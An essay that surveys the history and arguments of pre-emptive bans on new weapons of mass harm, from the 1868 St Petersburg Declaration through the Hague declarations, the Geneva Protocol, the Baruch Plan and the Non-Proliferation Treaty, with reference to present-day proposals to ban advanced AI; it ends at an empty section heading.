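# Banning New Weapons of Mass Harm as They Emerge: The Case For and Against

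## What it means to ban a weapon before it exists

A pre-emptive ban is an international agreement that forbids a weapon before any country has fielded it. States have agreed to a handful of these bans. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list rules against lasers built to blind people, against using the environment as a weapon, and against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space. States negotiated each agreement separately, and each covers one weapon or one place.

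A more ambitious proposal would make early prohibition a standing practice. In its strongest form, an international institution would watch for new technologies that could do harm on a very large scale and ban each one as it emerges, for all states without exception. The United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction already covered future weapons. It includes atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a single treaty banning all such future weapons.

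Recent proposals mostly stop short of a power to ban weapons. The World Economic Forum's *Should we ban weapons that don't even exist yet?* (2016) criticized the use of separate committees, with different participating states, for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber weapons, even though new threats tend to appear where technologies combine. The article called for one platform to monitor emerging technologies and make recommendations. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, likewise wants standing international frameworks that can act ahead of events, so that governments don't have to design a new response each time. AI has made the idea more urgent. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules.

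### Five arrangements that people confuse

A total ban forbids every state from developing, making, holding or using a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers all of these stages, is an example. The proposal calls for a ban at least this strict.

A moratorium suspends an activity for a fixed term, or until the parties meet some condition, and leaves open what happens afterwards. In the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, campaigners have called for both a moratorium on development and a full ban modelled on the treatment of chemical and biological weapons (World Economic Forum, 2016).

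A non-proliferation regime lets a few states keep a weapon and stops the rest from acquiring it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the standard case. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe such a regime as a club whose members agree on norms for handling the weapon and compensate outsiders for going without. Under the nuclear treaty, outsiders promise not to build the bomb and submit to inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Advocates of total bans sometimes cite this record, although it comes from a regime in which some states kept the bomb. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the world's handling of nuclear proliferation as a precedent for an international ban on the most capable AI systems.

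A use limit restricts how states may use a weapon but lets them possess it. At the time of the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship, but states could still own submarines. The best-known pre-emptive ban, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, is closer to a use limit than its name suggests. It forbids states to use or transfer the weapon (Crootof, 2015, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*), but does not forbid them to develop or own it.

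In a research pause, scientists stop their own experiments while they work out safeguards. In the mid-1970s, biologists suspended certain work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, ahead of a conference at Asilomar in California. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that the pause was strictly temporary and was meant to let the research continue under guidelines. The scientists who attended the conference were among those most determined to end the pause.

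### Dual use, purpose and verification

Much of the difficulty in writing any such rule comes from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Emery-Xu and colleagues open with a case from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina. Its researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and after a few hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules predicted to be far more toxic. The researchers did not work on weapons, and the same skills and computers are used to search for medicines. A rule banning the tools would have shut down a drug company, and one banning only their use for weapons would have required some way to detect what users intended.

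Treaty drafters have a tool for this called the general-purpose criterion, a clause that bans materials according to the purpose for which someone holds them. A clause against any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon covers new poisons that a list of named ones would miss, and it leaves the same chemical lawful in a factory that needs it for something else. The biological and chemical conventions both contain such a clause. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the laser protocol works in a similar way, because it bans lasers according to whether their makers designed them to blind and doesn't limit their power. The drawback is that somebody has to judge intentions, which are harder to inspect than objects.

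Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is complying with a treaty. Inspectors may visit sites, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States may rely on their own intelligence services, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their early missile treaties, or governments may only have to be open about destroying their stockpiles, as under the landmine ban. A pre-emptive ban is harder to verify by any of these methods, because there is no existing stockpile to track and nobody is quite sure what a secret programme would look like. States also hesitate to accept monitoring, because monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military weaknesses.

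### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if drafters could solve all that, they would still have to decide when to act. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

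*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why resistance to controlling a technology grows along with knowledge of its effects. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people build it into products, use it at scale and adjust their habits around it. The same process creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology.

Both halves of the dilemma look a little different for weapons. A weapon's makers intend harm, so the harm is seldom wholly unknown. But governments struggle to foresee how armies will use the weapon, what countermeasures will appear and how much it will matter in war. Lamberth and Scharre note that states unsure of such things may prefer to keep the weapon as an option. Late control is also harder for weapons than for, say, a polluting factory, because a state that gives up a weapon late may then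 face armed rivals.

The law review article reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but often softened. Regulators did comparatively well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a novel industrial process emits known pollutants. They had more trouble with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. The article is mainly about pollution and accidents, so applying its findings to arms is a stretch, but they would suggest that a new nerve agent is easier to ban early than AI in warfare.

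Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable, for instance by holding several technical options open and avoiding dependence on any one of them. Both supporters and opponents of early bans could cite this advice, because a ban is probably easier to lift than an arsenal is to dismantle, but it also rules out an option before anyone has learned what it would lead to.

### The case for acting early

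If a weapon is banned before it exists, no state has to give up an arsenal. Lamberth and Scharre accept that weapons may in some cases be easier to ban when armed forces have not yet adopted them and do not rely on them for defence. Once armed forces have adopted a weapon, negotiators end up bargaining over how many each side may keep, and even those agreements can lapse. The Atlantic Council notes that New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

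A weapon that does not exist also has no lobby, because no factory depends on contracts for it and no military service has built careers around it. Human Rights Watch (2016), arguing for a total ban on autonomous weapons, warned that technology is difficult to stop after large-scale investment and that countries would be reluctant to give up a weapon their competitors had. Trager similarly argues that destroying capabilities many actors already have may be much harder than keeping those actors from getting them.

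A state's support for a ban may also depend on whether it knows who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. A state that cannot tell whether it would win or lose a technology race has reason to prefer rules that limit the race and spare the loser. Once it grows confident of winning, it may lose interest in such rules, or come to favour rules that only keep others out. If that is right, delay makes agreement harder and also shifts the likely agreement from a total ban towards a non-proliferation regime.

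Human Rights Watch also argues for prohibiting the weapons rather than setting conditions on their use. If countries hold the weapons and only regulate their use, it says, commanders in desperate circumstances will be tempted to misuse them, and outsiders will have to assess each use case by case, whereas under a ban any use is a violation. Lamberth and Scharre's history lends this some support, since complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow some uses.

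Human Rights Watch appeals to the precautionary principle to justify acting without full knowledge. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to weapons, the principle directly addresses the early half of Collingridge's dilemma. Governments that follow it must accept that they will sometimes ban a weapon that would have turned out to be tolerable.

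### The case against

Opponents doubt that anyone can write such a ban. Crootof found no consensus on what separates the "fully" autonomous weapons that campaigners fear from systems that armed forces already deploy widely. Human Rights Watch replies that treaty negotiators usually settle the exact definition last, as they did for landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. That is a fair account of how diplomats work, but landmines and cluster munitions were already familiar, and Crootof observes that states already understood the effects of blinding lasers when they banned them.

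A second worry is that a ban would block useful technology. Some critics hope that autonomous technology will spare civilians by making attacks more precise, and others fear that a ban on development would extend even to self-driving cars. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) points to the laser protocol, which left military range-finding and guidance alone and did not stop laser eye surgery from becoming routine. The organisation would prohibit only research on technology that has no use outside fully autonomous weapons, or that its developers explicitly intend for them. This limit answers the objection, but exempting civilian work also gives governments more room to hide forbidden work inside it.

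Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, fear that other states, China in particular, would cheat on a ban. They argue that in the United States a treaty has the force of law and people mostly obey it, while a state without the rule of law can sign and keep developing the weapon. The cheat would also keep learning about the weapon after the honest party had stopped. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as quickly as possible and deny its rivals the technology. Their historical evidence is Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The German example fits the argument about monitoring poorly, because by their own account the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped.

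Enforcing a ban can itself be dangerous. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts that signatories might have to use military force against a state determined to develop frontier AI. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that addressing one existential risk can create others, including war.

A ban that lets no one hold the weapon troubles even some people who favour early action. Trager expects that some powerful states will not forgo autonomous weapons, and writes that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". At least for those weapons, Trager prefers a non-proliferation regime with security guarantees for the states that go without. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further, finding no clear case in which major powers held back from developing a potent military technology that had no ready substitute.

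### Three questions for every attempt

Several scholars have compared past arms control efforts to find out why some last. Crootof combined a list of traits with one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, and arrived at twelve that make a ban more likely to succeed. Two of these traits conflict when the weapon is new. A ban is more likely to succeed if no state has yet integrated the weapon into its forces, but less likely if the weapon is novel and nobody understands its effects well. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) groups the influences on arms control into desirability, meaning whether states want restraint, and feasibility, meaning whether they can achieve it. Three simple questions cover most of these influences when comparing attempts more than a century apart.

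The parties to a ban need to define the weapon so that a government can tell what it must not do, even after the technology changes.

Compliance with a ban counts as checkable if other states would have learned of a violation in time to respond, whether through formal inspection or any other means.

Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and Crootof treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether control succeeds. For example, most governments have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because they regard them as uniquely useful.

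## The first bans on new weapons, 1868 to 1925

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 there was a modified version that also exploded on hitting something soft, such as a soldier's body. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country take advantage of it, and proposed an international ban.

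The agreement that followed, the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, was the first formal treaty against using a particular weapon in war. Its parties agreed not to use any projectile weighing less than 400 grams that explodes or carries inflammable material. The weight limit meant that the ban covered such rifle bullets but not artillery shells, which every army meant to keep.

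According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling as many men as possible is enough to do that. By this reasoning, weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, go beyond that aim, so using them is contrary to the laws of humanity. The argument depends heavily on the word "uselessly". An ordinary bullet already takes a soldier out of the fight, so an exploding one adds little except pain. The argument is much weaker against a weapon that wins battles in a way nothing else can, however terrible its effects.

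The ban applied only in wars between its parties and lapsed as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. Britain had wanted the ban to be reciprocal, which left its army free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

Prussia had asked for a wider inquiry into other weapons. Britain resisted because its army was small and relied on invention to make up for numbers. The parties promised only to seek an understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" in view of "future improvements which science may effect in the armament of troops". They did not create a body to watch for such improvements or set a timetable for discussing them, but diplomats took up the promise thirty-one years later, at the first Hague Peace Conference.

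### What the Hague conference refused to ban

Tsar Nicholas II called the conference of 1899 when Russia could hardly afford the quick-firing artillery that Germany and Austria-Hungary had just bought. His delegates proposed freezing the size of armies for five years and stopping improvements in several kinds of weapon. *The Peace Conference at The Hague* (Holls, 1900), an account by a member of the American delegation, records what happened to these proposals.

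The delegates unanimously rejected a ban on more powerful gunpowder, after the American captain William Crozier pointed out that a stronger powder might burn cooler and make rifles last longer. They voted down a ban on new high explosives, twelve to nine. Nine states voted to ban automatic rifles, six voted against and six abstained. Crozier thought this vote especially significant, because the rifles were already well known but no country had adopted them. Russia was the only great power in favour, and the conference left the matter to governments.

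Russia also wanted to prohibit all new means of destruction, such as those based on electricity or chemistry, arguing that existing weapons were sufficient. This was an early proposal for a general ban on future weapons. The delegates set it aside after a short discussion.

The delegates did agree on three narrow declarations, each restricting only the use of a weapon. The *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* targeted one already in service, the British "dum-dum" bullet, named after the arsenal near Calcutta that made it. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, protested that ordinary bullets did not reliably stop an attacker and cited a man in India who could still walk after being hit five times. Few other armies used expanding bullets, so most delegations gave up little by voting for the ban.

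The 1899 declaration identifies the forbidden bullets partly by their construction, for example a hard envelope that does not cover the whole core. The Americans preferred a general rule against bullets that cause excessive injury, but other delegates replied that nobody would agree on what counted as excessive. *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2011) judges the treaty effective after more than a century, with violations alleged but none proven. Defining the bullets by their construction has probably helped, because anyone who recovers an unfired cartridge can see how its bullet is made.

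### The balloon moratorium

In the balloon declaration, formally *Declaration (IV,1)*, the parties agreed to a five-year moratorium on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature".

Balloons of the time were poorly suited to bombing because free balloons drifted with the wind. When the Austrians tried to bomb Venice with small unmanned balloons in 1849, the wind changed and carried many of them back over the Austrian lines. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, uses the conference minutes to explain what delegates thought they were giving up. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael wanted a ban because he foresaw balloons dropping gas on troops. Other delegates worried about bombs falling on civilians.

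A sub-committee first approved a permanent ban on bombing from balloons. In the full committee, Crozier moved to limit the ban to five years, and the delegates agreed unanimously. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to use without hitting people who had nothing to do with the war, but that later inventions might fix this. General Mounier of France also thought that better balloons "may become a practical and lawful means of waging war". Ardagh, who supported the limit too, had argued before the conference that accurate bombing might spare lives by ending sieges sooner, since hunger had killed more Parisians than shellfire in the siege of 1870–71.

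On this account, the time limit had a humanitarian logic, because an objection that a weapon can't be aimed should end when the aiming improves. Royse is more cynical and holds that states had merely given up something useless. He writes that no power had ever voluntarily restricted an effective weapon to its own disadvantage.

The second Hague conference, in 1907, gives some reason to side with Royse. The ban had expired for its parties on 4 September 1905, less than two years after the Wright brothers first flew, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. When Belgium proposed renewing it, airships could be steered, but nobody had shown that they could bomb accurately, so the humanitarian objection still stood. Yet France and Russia were among five states that voted against renewal in committee, according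 to the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*, a news report from The Hague. Thirty states voted for it and nine abstained, while Germany made its approval conditional on unanimity.

Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but supported its renewal because it had begun to worry that aircraft would undermine its naval supremacy. This complicates Royse's argument a little, since a weapon's promise can lead states to support a ban if they expect the weapon to put them at a disadvantage.

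The *Declaration prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* renewed the ban until the end of a third peace conference. Among the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the renewal, according to lagen.nu's entry on the 1899 balloon declaration. The third conference never met, so the renewal is formally still in force, although it has had almost no effect.

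In 1911 Italy, which had not joined the renewal, dropped bombs from an aeroplane during its war with the Ottoman Empire. By the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. The 1907 conference had also extended the ban on attacking undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", which covered aircraft, but it did not settle which towns counted as undefended. A commission of jurists drafted fuller rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. Scharre and Lamberth add that states found limits on bombing hard to keep, showing some restraint at first but abandoning it when they faced the difficulties of wartime.

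The time limit on the balloon ban left its supporters, rather than the states that wanted to escape it, with the burden of acting. A state could leave either of the other two Hague declarations only by denouncing it openly and waiting a year, but the balloon ban expired on its own. In 1907 its supporters had to win the argument again, against governments that now had airships. Delegates had chosen a short term precisely so that they would be free to act when the technology improved. Sunset clauses make a ban easier to accept for states that are unsure of a weapon's future value, but for the same reason they tend to expire just as the weapon becomes useful. It is less clear how much the clause helped win agreement in 1899, since the sub-committee had already approved a permanent ban, although the Romanian delegates objected to one.

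### Gas shells and gas cylinders

The gas ban had no expiry date, but it still collapsed. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such shells yet. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer, objected that nobody could show a weapon to be cruel before it existed, and the United States did not join. Britain joined this declaration and the one on bullets in August 1907, as the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) records.

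The wording left two gaps. A shell that also scattered shrapnel did not have spreading gas as its "sole object", and in October 1914 German guns fired shells that combined shrapnel with a chemical irritant. The text also did not cover gas released without a projectile. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches.

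Germany's defenders argued that cylinders were not projectiles and pointed to earlier French use of tear gas. Their critics answered that the Hague rules on land warfare separately forbade poison. lagen.nu's entry on the gas declaration supports the critics' broader reading, because it treats the declaration as applying older customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering to one weapon.

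Better drafting would have removed the excuse, but it probably would not have prevented the attacks. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos in September 1915. By 1916 both sides were firing shells filled with lethal gas, which was exactly what the declaration prohibited. The declaration stopped binding anyone once a non-party joined a war, so it lapsed when the United States entered in April 1917. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* concludes that the Hague conferences had little effect on warfare in the first quarter of the century.

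### The Geneva Protocol

After the war, governments tried again to ban gas warfare. A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 never took effect because France did not ratify it. In June 1925 a conference in Geneva adopted the protocol that became the main law on the subject.

The Geneva Protocol bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of all similar liquids, materials or devices. This closed both gaps in the 1899 text, because the ban applied however the gas was delivered and whatever else the shell contained. At Poland's suggestion, the conference also banned bacteriological warfare, although no army had yet used germs as a battlefield weapon.

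The protocol did not forbid states to develop, make or store any of these weapons, and it provided for no inspections. The naval treaties of the same period, by contrast, capped warships.

France, Britain and the Soviet Union, among others, narrowed the protocol further through reservations, which are conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. The protocol would bind them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas first. For these states it amounted to a promise not to use gas first. It also gave them a reason to keep stocks of gas, since a country without any could not retaliate with it.

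The United States signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, and Japan did not ratify it until 1970. Italy had ratified it and Ethiopia joined in 1935, but the Italian air force used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas in China before ratifying the protocol.

### Why gas was rare on the battlefields of the Second World War

Germany, Britain and the United States had large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use them against one another in battle. Historians usually attribute this to the law, fear of retaliation or the weapon's low military value.

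The law alone cannot explain much. It did not stop Italy from using gas, and neither the United States nor Japan was a party, yet American forces did not use gas in the Pacific. Moral scruples did not keep Germany from using gas on the battlefield, since its government murdered people in gas chambers. The protocol may still have helped by marking a clear threshold. Scharre and Lamberth argue that a simple "no gas" rule is easier to keep than a graduated one, because each side knows what to expect of the other. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did first, much the same rule that the reservations had produced.

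Fear of retaliation fits the pattern of use better. Ethiopia had no gas to use against Italy in return, and China had little means of retaliating against Japan. Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Scharre and Lamberth argue more generally that armies at war fear enemy reprisals far more than international condemnation. The explanation is weaker for the Pacific in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States and American planners were considering using gas in an invasion. The war ended before they had to decide.

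Governments held back partly because gas had low military value, though its value depended on the target. Gas had caused perhaps one in a hundred military deaths in the First World War, and by 1939 the major armies had masks and training. It could also slow down the army that used it. It was far more effective against unprotected Ethiopian troops. When Churchill asked his military planners in July 1944 to examine using gas against Germany, they advised against it, partly because they doubted it would be decisive and partly because they expected German retaliation. Both sides were easier to deter because they had so little to gain from using gas. Governments kept their stocks, and a treaty requiring them to destroy chemical weapons took effect only in 1997.

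## Nuclear weapons: from a proposed total ban to limits on spread and testing, 1946 to 2026

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted talks on the atomic bomb to begin before anyone had one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start negotiating international control. Neither leader took up the idea. By the time governments negotiated in 1946, the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs and was the only country that had them.

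In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", a category the UN defined in 1948. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan on 14 June. He hoped that controlling the bomb would make it possible to ban other such weapons too.

### The Baruch Plan

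Baruch took most of his plan from a report a group of consultants had written for the State Department that March. The group included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants thought inspection alone could not control a dual-use technology like atomic energy, because a country able to build a reactor for electricity could also build one to make plutonium for bombs.

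*The Baruch Plan* (1946), reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed taking dangerous nuclear work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would run every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and own what those plants produced. Countries could still operate research reactors and do other safe work under licence, and the Authority would revise the line between safe and dangerous work as the science changed.

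This arrangement would have made inspection much simpler. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would have been breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have had to work out what the owner intended. The drawback was that the Authority would also have had to be the world's leading expert on atomic explosives, with the sole right to research them. Baruch believed that an agency that fell behind would not recognise misuse.

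The Authority would spread its plants around the world. The consultants hoped that each side would be left with some of them if the scheme collapsed. But Baruch admitted that a government might build a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant on its territory, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Because the warning time was so short, Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto action against a violator, but Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for atomic violations.

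Baruch proposed a sequence of steps, without dates, in which the United States would give up its bombs last. It would release some information during the negotiations, more once the treaty was ratified, and the rest as international control advanced. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working, with penalties in place.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have had to open its territory to a survey of raw materials near the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process while keeping its own bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made much the same complaint in 1946. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and the plan required it to show both immediately.

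### The Soviet answer and the failure of the plan

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, an N.Z. Press Association news report from New York. They would pass their own laws to punish violators, and the Security Council veto would remain.

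The UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) contain Gromyko's objections to the American plan. He called the plan one-sided, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, and complained that the plan postponed the ban indefinitely. He also argued that if countries could agree to prohibit gas and germ warfare, they had even more reason to prohibit the atomic bomb. This was an odd precedent for a disarmament treaty because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 let countries keep their gas. Baruch had already rejected "simple renunciation" because earlier attempts at it had failed.

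The Soviet Union also objected that the Authority would interfere in a country's economic life. This concern was plausible, since the Authority would control mines and power plants, and most UN members were politically closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. But Gromyko also played down inspection, without which the United States would have had to rely on Soviet promises when it disarmed.

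Documents from Stalin's archive show that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, knew this was a weak point. In November 1946 Molotov proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The inspection bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

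At the end of December the commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had so many problems that fixing one or two would not have saved it. The veto, which Baruch treated as essential, was probably among the least important. If a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could go to war against it even without the Security Council's approval.

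The order of disarmament mattered much more. Only the United States had the bomb, so any sequence would leave one side vulnerable. Inspections that satisfied the Americans would also have revealed Soviet military secrets, a conflict that scholars call the transparency-security trade-off. American leaders were in no hurry to solve these problems, since they wanted the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe and many expected their monopoly to last for years. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

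The United States had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, so even a very small arsenal was enough to obstruct a ban. This somewhat supports acting before anyone has the weapon, as Bohr wanted. But it's hard to say whether his approach would have worked, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the American project and Stalin might have wanted a bomb regardless.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

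In the 1950s governments tried to end nuclear testing, a smaller goal than banning the weapons altogether. Fallout had made testing unpopular, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Tests were also much easier to detect than hidden bombs.

The Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same, but they continued. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts around the world could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would begin, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union,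 which had resumed testing, continued into the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

Nobody built the monitoring posts. Each side relied on its own seismometers and on aircraft that collected radioactive dust. These methods worked well for explosions in the air, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. The three governments also had not agreed on exactly what counted as a test. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, which American officials decided the moratorium allowed.

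The moratorium consisted only of parallel promises, which soon weakened. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. In October it exploded a bomb of about fifty megatons, the largest ever. The United States began testing again underground within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, and in the atmosphere the following April.

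American instruments detected the Soviet tests at once, but Washington had not noticed the months of preparation. In a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury describes this as a general weakness of moratoria. Everyone can see when a country breaks a moratorium by testing, but the country may have been preparing in secret for a long time.

### The treaty of 1963

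Diplomats had nearly three years during the moratorium to find out where they disagreed. A ban on all tests would need inspectors on the ground to check suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev would accept two or three.

A smaller agreement was attractive because the tests of 1961 and 1962 had produced a great deal of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. In July negotiators in Moscow left underground testing out of the treaty and finished it in under two weeks.

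The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect one another's tests without inspectors. It did little to slow weapons development. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, notes that the nuclear powers continued testing underground. France and China did not join, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

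### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By this time an international atomic agency existed, though it was much weaker than the one Baruch had proposed. In 1953 Eisenhower had offered to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His offer led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants but does not run them. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that uranium had turned out to be more common than people thought in 1946, so controlling all the mines was no longer practical.

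Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prevent this and together drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. The other members promise never to acquire any.

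In return, those other members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and can expect help with it. All members promise to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for either. A member can leave with three months' notice.

Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it and watch it with cameras to check that none goes missing. For a long time inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

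The safeguards also leave a problem that Baruch's plan would have solved. A country can lawfully own a plant that enriches uranium for power stations, even though the same equipment can enrich it further for bombs. Other governments have to guess whether the owner will do that, and this uncertainty is a large part of the long dispute over Iran.

### How much the treaty achieved

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Besides the original five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. By most counts, a few dozen countries, including Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, South Korea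 and Libya, have considered a bomb or begun work on one, and most of them stopped.

Scholars disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty. Sceptics point out that countries with no interest in a bomb were the most likely to join, so a good record among members is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Many members also had an American promise of protection, which made a bomb less necessary. Taiwan had ratified the treaty and still worked towards a weapon, until American pressure ended the programme in 1988. South Korea gave up its effort in the 1970s under similar pressure.

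Defenders reply that the treaty made restraint safer, because a country could give up the bomb knowing that its neighbours had promised the same and that inspectors were checking. Inspections have also sometimes given early warning. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the samples inspectors had taken. Other governments then had more than a decade to act before the first North Korean test, but they failed to prevent it.

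The two explanations are hard to separate, because American pressure was easier to apply when a country had signed a promise and inspectors could show it was breaking that promise. The treaty probably made a real difference, but its record is weak evidence of how well it would have worked without a superpower willing to enforce it.

### Moratoria since the Cold War

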